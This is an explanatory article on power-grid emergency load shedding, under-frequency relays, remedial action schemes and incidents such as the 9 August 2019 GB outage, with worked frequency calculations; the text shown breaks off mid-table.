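# Emergency load shedding and system protection schemes: how power grids choose the least harmful failure

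## Why doing nothing on a power grid leads to a blackout

Emergency load shedding is the deliberate disconnection of some electricity customers to keep the rest of a power grid running. Engineers use "load" to mean both the electricity that customers draw and the customers and equipment that draw it. Grid companies shed load when the remaining equipment can't make up for lost generation or transmission lines. For the same purpose, they install automatic schemes that disconnect chosen power stations or lines, or split a grid into separate parts. The practice is decades old, and it is relevant to designers of AI controllers, who now also face the problem of what an automatic system should do when no available action is harmless.

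After a large power station fails, the only choice may be to cut off some customers within seconds or risk a blackout for all of them. A total blackout does harm out of proportion to its size, because a grid that has shut down completely is hard to restart. The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, according to the official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004).

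### Frequency, inertia and the time available

A grid carries alternating current, which repeatedly reverses direction. It completes 50 cycles per second, or 50 hertz (Hz), in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. The wires store almost no energy, so generators have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it. Conventional power stations do this with synchronous generators, which have heavy rotors whose speed sets the frequency of the current. Electromagnetic forces keep all the rotors on one grid in step, a condition called synchronism.

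When customers draw more power than the turbines deliver, the difference comes from the kinetic energy of the spinning rotors, which slow down and lower the frequency across the whole grid. A surplus speeds the rotors up and raises the frequency. Frequency therefore tracks the balance between generation and demand, and a device in any substation can measure it without a message from a control room.

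Power engineers call the energy in those spinning rotors inertia. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), written for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, puts the stored energy of a 1,000 MW generator at about 4 gigawatt-seconds (GW·s), enough to cover its full output for four seconds. The generator contributes the same inertia whether it is producing 600 MW or 1,000 MW, as long as it is connected and spinning. Wind farms, solar plants and batteries connect through power electronics and do not inherently add inertia, though they can respond to a falling frequency much faster than a steam valve can.

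The speed of the fall follows from the energy balance. The rotors give up energy at a rate equal to the shortage, and because kinetic energy goes with the square of speed, a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy. That gives the rate of change of frequency (RoCoF), in hertz per second:

RoCoF = ΔP · f₀ / (2 · E)

Here ΔP is the power imbalance, f₀ the nominal frequency and E the energy stored in the machines that are still connected.

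If a 50 Hz grid with 10 GW of load suddenly loses 1.6 GW of generation, and the remaining machines store 40 GW·s of energy, frequency falls at 1.6 × 50 / (2 × 40), or 1 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it passes 49 Hz after one second and reaches 47.5 Hz after 2.5 seconds. Disconnecting 1.6 GW of customers, or 16% of the load, within those 2.5 seconds would stop the fall but would not bring frequency back to 50 Hz.

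The numbers in this example are invented, but the rate at which frequency falls is realistic. When Spain and Portugal separated from the rest of the European grid in July 2021, their frequency fell at 0.7 Hz per second. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, the rate in Portugal exceeded 1.5 Hz per second. Both figures come from *Retrospective and Lessons from a blackout* (2025), an early analysis by the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC.

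The calculation treats the rate of frequency decline as constant, although the stored energy shrinks as the rotors slow. Correcting for this shortens the fall to 47.5 Hz to about 2.4 seconds. The calculation also treats the grid as one big rotor, although frequency differs somewhat from place to place in the first moments. Most importantly, it treats load as fixed. Many motors draw less power when they turn more slowly, and Denholm and colleagues give a typical US estimate of a 1–2% drop in load for each 1% drop in frequency. In the example, this would lengthen the fall from 2.5 seconds to between three and four. It would not prevent the collapse, because even at the upper estimate load and generation would balance again only at 46 Hz.

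The time available depends heavily on how much generation is lost. Denholm and colleagues work through a 60 Hz grid on which 30 generators of 1,000 MW serve 30,000 MW of load and one of them fails. Each of the other 29 supplies about 34 MW more from its rotor, and frequency starts to fall at 0.26 Hz per second. Allowing for the response of load, frequency reaches 59.5 Hz, where automatic load shedding begins in most of the United States, after 2.2 seconds. The time is about one second for a loss of 2,000 MW and more than six seconds for a loss of 500 MW. No operator can diagnose a fault and choose which districts to cut in that time, so the first cuts have to be automatic.

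### How a shortage becomes a cascade

Low frequency is dangerous mainly because generators disconnect rather than run at a speed that could wreck them. Large frequency deviations cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades, as the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force explained. Owners therefore fit protective relays, which measure a quantity such as frequency, voltage or current and open a circuit breaker when it passes a preset limit. The breaker is a heavy switch that disconnects the equipment. INESC TEC notes that ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, has recommended that generating units stay connected for at least 30 minutes at any frequency between 47.5 and 51.5 Hz. Outside that band, a unit may disconnect to avoid damage.

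Disconnecting makes sense for the owner of a single turbine, since a damaged machine can't generate, but it removes supply when the grid is already short of power. Suppose that in the 10 GW example another 1 GW of plant, with 4 GW·s of stored energy, disconnects at 47.5 Hz. The shortage grows to 2.6 GW, the stored energy drops to about 36 GW·s, and the frequency falls at about 1.8 Hz per second instead of 1. The next generators reach their limits sooner, and when they disconnect, the frequency falls faster still. A chain like this, in which each disconnection overloads or destabilises what remains, is called a cascade, and it can continue until no generator is left on the grid.

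Load shedding has to start before generators disconnect, because every generator lost worsens the imbalance between supply and demand. Planners therefore set it to act at frequencies above those at which generators disconnect. *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding and Load Shedding Plans Reliability Standards* (2011), a proposed rule from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, describes this practice and the reason for it.

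Cascades also run through transmission lines. Power divides among all the available paths according to their impedance, so when one line opens, its flow shifts at once to the others. Those lines heat up and sag, and their relays may open them too. The Northeast blackout of 9 November 1965 began this way, when relays opened five lines between Toronto and a plant on the Niagara River, one after another. *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* (Hauer and Dagle, 1999) traces the blackout to relay thresholds that were below the recent flows on those lines, which were unusually high but still safe. The system operators did not know about the thresholds, and no equipment was in danger when the first relay acted. Power that could no longer reach Toronto surged back into New York, and the blackout affected some 30 million people.

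Such a surge can also pull groups of generators out of step. Even a modest loss of synchronism can damage machines, and a severe one breaks the grid into electrical islands, each with its own frequency and surplus or shortage of power.

### Voltage is a separate problem

Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a grid, but voltage varies by location. It depends on reactive power, the part of the power flow that builds up and releases electric and magnetic fields in equipment instead of doing lasting work. Motors and transformers cannot run without it. The Task Force's chapter *Overview of the North American Electric Power System* explains that transmission lines produce reactive power when lightly loaded and consume it when heavily loaded, and that under heavy load it travels only short distances. A region short of reactive power therefore cannot easily draw it from a distant one. Voltage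 in that region sags, and past a certain point it collapses uncontrollably. Relays then disconnect load or generators to prevent damage.

The collapse can be slow. In New York City in July 1977, the blackout came 59 minutes after the lightning strike that started the trouble. A grid can also collapse while its frequency looks healthy, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission noted that shedding load on a frequency signal does not help then. Excess voltage is dangerous too. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that in Iberia in 2025, automatic load shedding operated but could not stop a cascade of generators disconnecting on overvoltage.

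Customers' equipment can also start a disturbance. On 22 July 2026 a large amount of power abruptly disconnected from the grid of PJM, the largest in the United States, and sensors picked up voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago. The event was centred on northern Virginia, which has the world's largest collection of data centres. McLaughlin (2026) reported that day in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that the cause was unknown, but regulators were already studying how to manage sudden drops in demand from data centres and crypto miners.

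### Restarting a dead grid

A blackout lasts hours or days, so letting the grid fail and then switching it back on is a poor policy. Recovery is slow because most power stations need electricity from the grid for the pumps, fans and controls that start them. Only some, called black-start units, can start without an outside supply. Operators start those first, energise a few lines around each one, connect a little load, and use the resulting island to start other stations. Later they match the frequencies of neighbouring islands and join them.

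Each step is delicate because a newly restarted island has hardly any inertia. INESC TEC reported that Portuguese operators in April 2025 reconnected load in blocks of around 5 MW at first, then 10 and 30 MW. The RoCoF formula shows the effect of block size on an island with a single 100 MW generator that stores 0.4 GW·s. If operators connect 5 MW of customers before the generator has raised its output, frequency begins to fall at about 0.3 Hz per second. If they connect 30 MW at once, it begins to fall at nearly 1.9 Hz per second, faster than in the collapse in the worked example. Some of the restarted Iberian islands collapsed again.

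The blackout began at 12:33 Spanish time. The Portuguese transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 the next day, according to Power Peak Digest. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had re-energised every transmission substation by 04:00 and restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00 (Red Eléctrica, 2025). This was good by historical standards. After the 1977 New York blackout, restoration took about 25 hours, and re-energising the network caused considerable damage to equipment.

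### The defences in the order they act

Operators try to run the grid so that they never need an emergency cut. The main rule, the N-1 criterion, is that the grid must always be able to lose its most important single generator or transmission facility without pushing anything else past its emergency limits. After such a loss, operators must identify the new worst case and prepare for it. At the time of the 2003 blackout, North American policy gave them at most 30 minutes to do this. A second failure can happen before they finish, and failures that come close together are often connected, as when one lightning strike hits two lines on the same towers. A few areas, including some big cities, therefore operate to N-2, which covers the loss of two facilities at once.

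When a loss occurs, inertia slows the fall in frequency, and reserves are the first response. A governor on each participating generator detects the drop in speed and opens a valve to admit more steam or water. This works only on machines running below full output, and valves and turbines take time to respond, which is a serious limitation when the whole margin is 2.5 seconds. Batteries and other equipment with fast electronics can act sooner. Control room operators then raise output at other stations over the following minutes to bring frequency back to normal.

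The next step is contracted demand cuts, which leave everyone's lights on. Some customers, typically industrial ones, have agreed that the grid company may interrupt their supply, and their equipment can disconnect automatically when frequency falls. Texas has made particular use of this because its grid is the smallest of the three main US grids and has a lot of wind power. Hydroelectric storage plants are also convenient to disconnect when they are pumping water uphill.

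When frequency falls far enough, automatic under-frequency load shedding disconnects firm load, meaning customers who have not agreed to any interruption. It disconnects them in blocks, without warning, and each further drop in frequency triggers another block until the fall stops or no blocks remain.

The last defence is controlled islanding, which means splitting the grid along chosen lines so that a failing part does not bring down a healthy one. Splitting does not always come last, because a violent disturbance can break a grid apart before any load shedding has begun, and the shedding then has to balance whatever islands are left. That happened on 17 January 1994, when an earthquake near Los Angeles knocked out so much transmission that the whole western North American grid broke up. In the Pacific Northwest, the under-frequency controls operated for the first time, went through two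 of their seven levels, and, in Hauer and Dagle's account, considerably reduced the disruption.

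## How under-frequency load shedding works

Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) needs no central controller. Grid companies install frequency relays in substations across the network, and relays with the same setting act at almost the same moment without communicating. Each relay opens a breaker that usually controls a feeder, a distribution line that serves a neighbourhood or a group of sites. European documents call the method low frequency demand disconnection.

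### From measurement to open breaker

A small transformer gives the relay a scaled-down copy of the local voltage. The relay can find the frequency by timing the cycles of that wave, which last 20 milliseconds at 50 Hz and about 20.4 milliseconds at 49 Hz. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for frequency relays (IEC, 2019) also covers other methods, such as Fourier analysis of the sampled voltage. European relays must have settings 0.05 Hz apart, and near 49 Hz one such step changes the length of a cycle by only about 0.02 milliseconds. Relays therefore generally combine several cycles into one reading, which takes a tenth of a second for five cycles.

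When the reading drops below the setting, a timer starts. If frequency recovers before the timer runs out, the relay resets and the feeder stays connected. Otherwise, the relay sends a current to the breaker's trip coil, which releases a spring or latch. The breaker's contacts then open, cutting power to everyone on the feeder.

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/1388* (2016), which covers the connection of distribution networks and large consumers to the transmission grid, sets the European requirements for this equipment. The relay must operate within 150 milliseconds of frequency reaching its setting. Engineers must be able to block it when voltage falls below a chosen level between 30% and 90% of normal, because a nearby short circuit can distort the voltage enough to produce a false frequency reading. The equipment must also indicate which way power is flowing, because a feeder with many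 solar panels may be exporting power, and disconnecting it would then deepen the shortage.

The breaker stays open after the frequency recovers, because if every feeder reconnected automatically at that point, the returning load could push the frequency back down. The transmission operator therefore sets the conditions for reconnection, and under the same regulation nobody may install automatic reconnection without the operator's authorisation.

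### Four blocks in the 10 GW example

The grid in the earlier example has 10 GW of load, loses 1.6 GW of generation and keeps 40 GW·s of stored energy. Its frequency falls at 1 Hz per second, or 0.625 Hz per second for each gigawatt of shortage. Suppose planners have divided part of the load into four blocks of 0.5 GW each, set to disconnect at 49.0, 48.8, 48.6 and 48.4 Hz, and each block's breakers open 0.2 seconds after frequency reaches its setting.

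| Time after the loss | Event | Frequency | Shortage after the event | Frequency then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.6 GW of generation fails | 50.00 Hz | 1.6 GW | falls at 1.00 Hz/s |
| 1.00 s | Frequency reaches the first setting | 49.00 Hz | 1.6 GW | falls at 1.00 Hz/s |
| 1.20 s | First block disconnects; frequency reaches the second setting | 48.80 Hz | 1.1 GW | falls at 0.69 Hz/s |
| 1.40 s | Second block disconnects | 48.66 Hz | 0.6 GW | falls at 0.38 Hz/s |
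| 1.57 s | Frequency reaches the third setting | 48.60 Hz | 0.6 GW | falls at 0.38 Hz/s |
| 1.77 s | Third block disconnects | 48.53 Hz | 0.1 GW | falls at 0.06 Hz/s |
| 3.77 s | Frequency reaches the fourth setting | 48.40 Hz | 0.1 GW | falls at 0.06 Hz/s |
| 3.97 s | Fourth block disconnects | 48.39 Hz | none (0.4 GW surplus) | rises at 0.25 Hz/s |

The first three blocks disconnect 1.5 GW of customers and nearly stop the fall in under two seconds, while frequency is still a full hertz above the level at which generators may start to disconnect. This leaves a shortage of 0.1 GW. If reserves supply that much within the next two seconds, the scheme cuts no more customers. If they don't, frequency falls slowly to the fourth setting, and the scheme cuts a total of 2 GW to cover a loss of 1.6 GW.

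Frequency now rises too far, passing 50 Hz about six and a half seconds after the fourth cut. Without correction, it would take another six seconds to reach 51.5 Hz, the upper end of the band in which generators should stay connected. Governors would normally close steam and water valves well before then, but only on stations that can reduce output quickly.

The calculation again holds load fixed, but here that simplification changes the outcome. At 48.5 Hz, the remaining 8.5 GW of load would fall by about 0.25 GW, using the lower of the typical US estimates of load response. That is more than the 0.1 GW shortage, so frequency would rise after the third block was disconnected and settle near 49.4 Hz, and the fourth block would stay connected. Whether customers with another 0.5 GW of load lose power therefore depends on how many motors are running, which planners can only estimate.

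### Choosing the settings

The first threshold has to be high enough to leave time before generators disconnect, and low enough that reserves can act first. In the example, raising it from 49.0 to 49.5 Hz would gain half a second, but it would also cut off customers in many smaller disturbances that reserves could have handled. Hydro-Québec, which runs Quebec's separate grid, considered a similar trade-off for a threshold that triggers load shedding when frequency stalls at a low level instead of recovering. Raising that threshold from 59.0 to 59.3 Hz would have cut off customers often without making the grid more reliable, so Quebec obtained a limit that lets its grid settle at a lower frequency.

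Smaller blocks match the shortage more closely. With blocks of 0.5 GW, the example ends either 0.1 GW short or 0.4 GW over, whereas blocks of 0.1 GW could in principle match the loss exactly. But all the thresholds have to fit in the narrow band between the first one and the frequency at which generators disconnect. If they are too close together, the frequency reaches the next threshold before the previous cut has taken effect.

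A longer delay protects against false readings and brief swings, but it can also let frequency fall further and disconnect too many customers. If the delay in the example were 0.5 seconds, frequency would reach all four settings within 1.65 seconds, by which time only the first block would have disconnected. All four blocks would eventually disconnect, even though three would have reduced the shortage to 0.1 GW.

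If the scheme sheds too little load, frequency keeps falling and generators disconnect in a cascade. Shedding too much can raise voltage as well as frequency, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power that the disconnected customers no longer absorb. Generators may then disconnect on high frequency or high voltage, creating a new shortage when the scheme has already used some of its blocks. There is still good reason to err towards cutting more, up to the point where the overshoot itself becomes dangerous. An unnecessary block leaves some customers without power for perhaps an hour, whereas shedding one block too few can black out the whole grid.

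### From the 1965 blackout to binding rules

Automatic load shedding was not yet general practice in North America when the Northeast blackout of 1965 split the region's grid into islands. Islands with too little generation collapsed within minutes. Utilities then widely installed under-frequency relays, and in 1968 the industry founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Its standards were voluntary until Congress provided for mandatory ones in 2005, after the 2003 blackout.

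The present North American rules are in NERC's standard PRC-006-5, *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*. Version 5 was still current in spring 2026, when WECC, the reliability body for the western grid, held a ballot on updating the standard's western provisions (WECC, 2026). Alberta will apply its own edition of version 5 from 1 July 2028, according to *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* from AESO, the province's grid operator.

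NERC sets the required result and lets planners choose the thresholds and block sizes. Planners use past events and system studies to identify parts of the grid that might break away as islands, then simulate each island with a shortage of up to 25%, where the shortage is load minus generation, divided by load. Frequency has to stay between a lower and an upper limit curve for 60 seconds, or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz. The upper curve guards against overshoot. The scheme in the 10 GW example would fail this test because a 25% shortage is 2.5 GW and its four blocks total only 2 GW.

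A separate limit applies to the ratio of voltage to frequency at large generators, because a high ratio forces too much magnetic flux through generators and transformers and overheats them. The ratio may exceed 1.10 times its normal value for at most 45 seconds in total and 1.18 times for at most two seconds. A generator running 3% below normal frequency exceeds 1.10 when its voltage is only 7% too high. Where a plan calls for it, transmission owners must also automatically switch capacitors, reactors and lines to hold voltage down after load shedding.

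Planners must repeat the simulations at least every five years and model generators whose owners have set them to disconnect early. A company that arms less than 85% of the load its plan requires commits NERC's most severe grade of violation. If part of the grid breaks away and its frequency falls far enough to trigger the scheme, planners have a year to assess how the scheme and its equipment performed. If they find deficiencies, they must reassess the design within two years of the event.

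European rules are more prescriptive. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), the EU's code on electricity emergencies and restoration, fixes the start and end of the scheme for each group of countries that shares one frequency. These are the values as the code stood at the end of 2020, when Great Britain was leaving the EU's rules:

| Requirement | Continental Europe | Nordic | Great Britain | Ireland |
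|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mandatory level | 49.0 Hz | 48.7–48.8 Hz | 48.8 Hz | 48.85 Hz |
| Load to disconnect at that level | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Final mandatory level | 48.0 Hz | 48.0 Hz | 48.0 Hz | 48.5 Hz |
| Total load to disconnect by then | 45% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Permitted deviation, in percentage points | ±7 | ±10 | ±10 | ±7 |
| Minimum number of steps | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Largest step | 10% | 15% | 10% | 12% |

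The percentages refer to a country's total load. Storage plants that are drawing power have to switch to generating or disconnect before the first customers lose supply. Ireland has the steepest scheme, shedding 60% of load within 0.35 Hz. That fits a small grid, where one large power station supplies a bigger share of the total, so frequency falls faster when it fails.

The North American method depends on the accuracy of the simulations, including what planners know about the settings on other companies' generators. The European method depends less on simulations, but the percentage of load actually shed can differ from the fixed percentage in the plan.

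Great Britain's scheme has nine stages, according to *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee. In England and Wales, the first stage disconnects 5% of demand when the frequency falls to 48.8 Hz. Another 5% follows at 48.75 Hz and 10% at 48.7 Hz, and six more stages bring the total to 60% at 47.8 Hz. Scotland starts at lower frequencies, 48.6 Hz in the north and 48.5 Hz in the south, and stops at 40%. Local network companies spread each stage's disconnections across their areas as evenly as they reasonably can, so that no single connection to the transmission grid loses far more load than the others.

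Until April 2007 the British stages extended down to 47.0 Hz. A technical panel moved them all into a 1 Hz range because it feared that the lower stages would act too late in an extreme event. The closer spacing makes shedding less precise. If frequency fell at 1 Hz per second, it would pass the settings of the first three stages within 0.1 seconds, before the first had disconnected anyone, so the scheme could disconnect 20% of demand almost at once.

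### Schemes that use the rate of fall, or voltage

A fixed scheme estimates the shortage by trial: it cuts a block, and if frequency keeps falling it cuts another. Adaptive schemes try to calculate the shortage at the start. Rearranging the RoCoF formula gives

ΔP = 2 · E · RoCoF / f₀

In the 10 GW example, an adaptive scheme could calculate a shortage of 1.6 GW from the measured fall of 1 Hz per second and the stored energy of 40 GW·s. It could then disconnect exactly that much load in one step when frequency reached 49.0 Hz. With the same 0.2-second delay, frequency would stop falling at 48.8 Hz, and the scheme would not disconnect a fourth block or create a surplus.

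E changes through the day as power stations start and stop, so the controller's value may be wrong. If it uses 50 GW·s when the true figure is 40, it calculates a shortage of 2 GW and cuts 0.4 GW too much. If it uses 30, it cuts 0.4 GW too little. RoCoF is also harder to measure than frequency, because small errors in two successive readings make a large error in their difference, and in the first moments after a fault the rate differs from place to place. A longer measuring window smooths out both effects but uses up the time the method is meant to save.

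The European Commission's rules on demand connection allow grid operators to use a trigger that combines low frequency with the rate of change of frequency (RoCoF). Shedding load in fixed blocks is a sensible backstop to such a trigger because it continues as long as frequency keeps falling, regardless of why the first estimate of the power shortfall was wrong.

Under-voltage load shedding deals with regional shortages of reactive power, which frequency relays do not detect. Its relays disconnect load when local voltage is low, and the load has to be in the affected area. European rules require these relays to measure all three phases, the separate alternating currents that a grid carries, so that a problem on a single wire is easier to tell from a general voltage drop. Control room operators may also start the cut, which is feasible when the voltage falls over minutes.

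The same rules pair this shedding with blocking of tap changers, the devices that adjust transformers to keep customers' voltage steady. When transmission voltage sags, tap changers restore customers' voltage. This also restores the power customers draw, which lowers the transmission voltage further. Blocking the tap changers prevents this and may avoid the need for load shedding. Hydro-Québec runs a centralised under-voltage scheme alongside its under-frequency relays.

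### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

The best-documented recent use of UFLS began when lightning struck a 400 kV line in Cambridgeshire at 16:52:33 on 9 August 2019. Such strikes are routine, and the line's protection cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds. The energy regulator Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) describes the events that followed.

About 150 MW of small generators on local networks disconnected because their relays responded to the sudden shift in the voltage wave. At the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm, the voltage control system became unstable and output dropped from 799 to 62 MW. A steam turbine producing 244 MW at the Little Barford gas plant shut down when its speed sensors gave conflicting readings. Within about a second, the grid had lost more than 1,130 MW.

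Frequency then fell faster than 0.125 Hz per second, the trip setting on many older small generators. Their owners had fitted rate-of-change-of-frequency (RoCoF) relays to stop them from feeding a piece of network that had separated from the main grid. No separation had happened, but the relays disconnected another 350–430 MW. The total loss reached about 1,500 MW, while the Electricity System Operator (ESO), which ran the national grid, held reserves for 1,000 MW.

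Reserve providers delivered 17% less than they should have within the first ten seconds and 14% less within thirty, but the reserves still stopped the fall at 49.1 Hz, 25 seconds after the strike. Frequency then recovered to 49.2 Hz. About a minute after the strike, rising steam pressure forced a gas turbine at Little Barford to shut down, which removed 210 MW. Another 200 MW or so of small generators disconnected when frequency was near 49 Hz, possibly because some owners had never updated their protection settings. Total losses reached at least 1,990 MW.

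The first stage of load shedding operated when frequency fell below 48.8 Hz, within 80 seconds of the lightning strike, according to networks.online's *What can we learn from August 9th?*. Local networks disconnected 892 MW of demand and 1.15 million customers, and frequency was back above 48.8 Hz within 200 milliseconds. Staff at Little Barford soon had to shut down their second gas turbine, which had been producing 187 MW, but the system still recovered. The ESO called on 1,240 MW of additional reserve and response, and frequency returned to 50 Hz within five minutes of the strike. Every customer had power again within 45 minutes.

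The ESO calculated that demand on the transmission system fell by only 350 MW, much less than the load that was cut, which means that about 550 MW of small generators disconnected at the same moment. E3C thought the load shedding had most likely caused these disconnections but did not rule out another mechanism, and it warned that the figure came from a simplified model. This uncertainty was hard to resolve because most network companies recorded generation on their lines only every half-hour.

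The EU's emergency code defines "netted demand" as load minus generation, seen from a given point on the system. This is what a transmission operator needs to reduce. That afternoon, more than a million customers lost power for a reduction of 350 MW, and the loss of Little Barford's second turbine then cancelled over half of that reduction. Only one stage had operated, so eight were still available. But a scheme that delivers about 40% of the expected relief would have to cut off far more customers to cover a larger loss.

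The first stage disconnected an average of about 4% of demand instead of the planned 5%, and some companies disconnected well under 4%. Ofgem attributed the shortfall mainly to the specification of certain relays, which would have operated if frequency had dropped slightly lower. The industry's Grid Code permitted that tolerance. E3C added that frequency had not stayed below 48.8 Hz long enough to trigger every relay, and that the 5% refers to winter peak demand. The two explanations are broadly consistent. Frequency recovered in about the time a relay needs to act, so the slower or slightly less sensitive relays never operated. The shortfall did no harm that day, but Ofgem pointed out that it could have forced further stages of disconnection.

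Other faults could also have mattered more in a worse emergency:

- Some of the feeders that the scheme cut contained companies that were supplying reserve power to the ESO, so it removed part of the help the grid was relying on.
- Two networks belonging to UK Power Networks reconnected customers before the ESO told them to, because of how their systems were configured. The companies later agreed to pay £1.5 million in total.
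- In southern Scotland, where shedding should not have started until 48.5 Hz, a wrong setting disconnected 22 MW at 48.8 Hz.

The customers who lost supply included Newcastle airport, two hospitals, a water treatment works, three London transport stations and the Wirral railway line near Liverpool. The airport and both hospitals switched to back-up generators. Ofgem also attributed problems at eight railway signalling sites to the load shedding, but E3C could confirm only two and was still investigating the other six. The Grid Code did not oblige companies to spare any of these kinds of site.

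The worst disruption came from equipment reacting to the low frequency itself, so it should not count as harm from the load shedding, although both happened within the same two minutes. On 29 Thameslink trains, the on-board protection shut the train down when frequency fell below 49 Hz, even though the railway's supply standard gives 47 Hz as the lower operating limit. Drivers could restart some, but 22 needed a technician. Passengers had to leave 30 stranded trains, and operators cancelled 371 services outright. An oil refinery shut itself down in the same way and took several weeks to return to full operation. A deeper fall in frequency would have exposed more equipment to the same problem.

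Ofgem concluded that losses on this scale made cutting off customers inevitable, even if the reserve providers had performed better. E3C described such coincident losses as rare, with only one earlier case in 25 years, in May 2008. But Ofgem also found that an ordinary fault on a single double-circuit line near Hull could have removed at least 1,600 MW that afternoon, including the small generators it would have disconnected, and caused a similar outage. This suggests that the event was not just bad luck. The ESO had sized its reserves for the loss of large power stations, and it usually allowed for the small generators that might disconnect with them only in bad weather or when it judged the cost worthwhile.

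Larger reserves would make load shedding rarer, but customers pay for them in their bills. Ofgem put spending on response and reserve in 2018/19 at £132 million, while E3C put it at more than £270 million. Since 2020 the system operator has set out this trade-off in an annual report, which Ofgem has to approve. In its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026), Ofgem accepted a proposal from NESO, the ESO's successor, to run the grid with less inertia. The policy lowers minimum inertia from 120 to 102 gigavolt-ampere-seconds (equivalent here to gigawatt-seconds) and adds 200 MW of fast frequency response. NESO expects no material increase in risk.

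By the RoCoF formula, the lower minimum means that frequency would initially fall at about 0.25 Hz per second after a 1,000 MW loss, up from 0.21. With no response, it would reach the first load-shedding stage after 4.9 seconds instead of 5.8. Both rates are well above the 0.125 Hz per second at which small generators disconnected in 2019, so the policy is safe only if their owners have changed those settings.

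## Special protection schemes that act on a recognised fault

Some faults leave frequency almost unchanged until it is too late for UFLS to help. Suppose a city on a 50 Hz grid draws 1,200 MW. Its own power stations supply 450 MW, and two parallel lines bring in the other 750 MW from a much larger grid. Each line can carry 500 MW continuously or 600 MW for 15 minutes, and above 600 MW its relays open it after two seconds. If one line fails, all 750 MW shifts to the other, which opens two seconds later. Frequency hardly moves during those two seconds because the city is still connected to the larger grid, so no under-frequency relay operates.

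The city is now short of 750 MW, over 60% of its load. If its power stations store 2 GW·s of energy, frequency drops at about 9.4 Hz per second and falls below 47.5 Hz after 0.27 seconds. A load-shedding block set to 49.0 Hz with a 0.2-second delay would disconnect after 0.31 seconds, by which time generators might already be shutting down. Disconnecting 150 MW of customers within two seconds of the first fault would have kept the second line in service and the rest of the city supplied.

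A special protection scheme can make that cut in time because it responds to the loss of the line itself. North American engineers now usually call it a remedial action scheme. NERC's glossary defines this as a scheme that detects predetermined system conditions and automatically takes corrective action, such as disconnecting generation or load or reconfiguring the grid. The definition excludes both UFLS by separate local relays and relays that only isolate faulty equipment. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), standard PRC-012-2, sets out the North American rules for these schemes.

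### From study to action

Planners begin with simulations. They open one line at many different levels of demand and imports, find the cases that end badly, and look for the smallest action that prevents each one. They then load the results into a controller as a decision table. For the city, with three blocks of customers of 100 MW each, it could look like this:

| Imports when one line fails | Action | Flow on the remaining line afterwards |
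|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 MW | None | Up to 500 MW |
| 500–600 MW | None; operators have 15 minutes to start local generation | 500–600 MW |
| 600–700 MW | Disconnect block 1 | 500–600 MW |
| 700–800 MW | Disconnect blocks 1 and 2 | 500–600 MW |
| 800–900 MW | Disconnect blocks 1, 2 and 3 | 500–600 MW |
| Over 900 MW | No adequate action; operators must reduce imports beforehand | – |

The controller reads the flow on both lines every few seconds and selects the matching row before any fault occurs, which engineers call arming. The scheme stays disarmed below 600 MW, so a false signal cannot cut anyone off.

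The controller detects the loss of a line by monitoring the positions of the circuit breakers at its ends, the signals from the line's relays, or both. When a line opens while the city is importing 750 MW, the controller sends a command over fibre-optic or radio links to the substations that feed blocks 1 and 2. If detection and logic take 0.05 seconds, communication 0.03 and the breakers 0.1, the city's load drops by 200 MW in about 0.2 seconds. The remaining line then carries 550 MW.

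The controller now disarms because its table applies only when two lines are in service. If the second line also fails, the city needs a different table or has to rely on UFLS. The same is true if both lines fail at once, because planners did not include that event in the table.

Other schemes disconnect generators. When a power station sends its output over two lines and one opens, the scheme can shut down part of the station to keep the other line from overloading or the remaining generators from falling out of step with the grid. Schemes can also switch lines, capacitors or reactors.

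The scheme lets the city import 900 MW instead of the 600 MW that the N-1 criterion would otherwise allow, which may save the cost of a third line or of running expensive local plants. NERC acknowledges that companies install some schemes for economic or operational advantage. The customers in the three blocks carry a risk they would not otherwise have, in exchange for cheaper power for everyone.

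### The duties of a scheme's owner

Before a new or altered scheme enters service, its owner must send the design and supporting studies to the reliability coordinator, an organisation that oversees the grid across several companies' areas. The coordinator normally has four months to review them. The owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator finds before switching the scheme on. NERC chose the coordinator because it has the widest view of the grid and is less likely to have a business interest in the scheme.

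At least every five years, planners must check that the scheme still solves the problem it was built for and does not interfere harmfully with other schemes or relays. They must also study two kinds of fault inside the scheme:

- If one component malfunctions and sets the scheme off by mistake, the grid must stay stable, with no cascade and with voltages and equipment loadings within their limits.
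- If one component fails when the scheme ought to act, the grid must still perform as well as the rules require for the original fault.

Schemes that a coordinator has designated "limited impact" are exempt from both tests. They must be unable to cause or contribute to a cascade, instability or voltage collapse, whether they act by mistake or fail to act.

Owners have 120 days to analyse each operation or failure to operate. Within six months of reporting or learning of a deficiency, they must submit a plan to correct it. They must also test the equipment at least every six years, or every 12 years for limited-impact schemes.

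These duties took more than a decade to become binding. NERC adopted a first version in 2005, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) would neither approve nor reject it until NERC supplied missing regional procedures. FERC approved a later version, PRC-012-2, in September 2017.

### Failing to act and acting wrongly

Protection engineers distinguish dependability, the certainty that a scheme operates when it should, from security, the certainty that it does not operate when it shouldn't. Measures that improve one often weaken the other. Suppose each line-loss detector has a 1% chance of missing a real loss during a storm and a 1% chance of sending a false signal. Assume also that the detectors fail independently and any false signals overlap in time.

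| Scheme operates on a signal from | Chance of missing a real loss | Chance of a false operation |
|---|---|---|
| A single detector | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two detectors | 0.01% | 1.99% |
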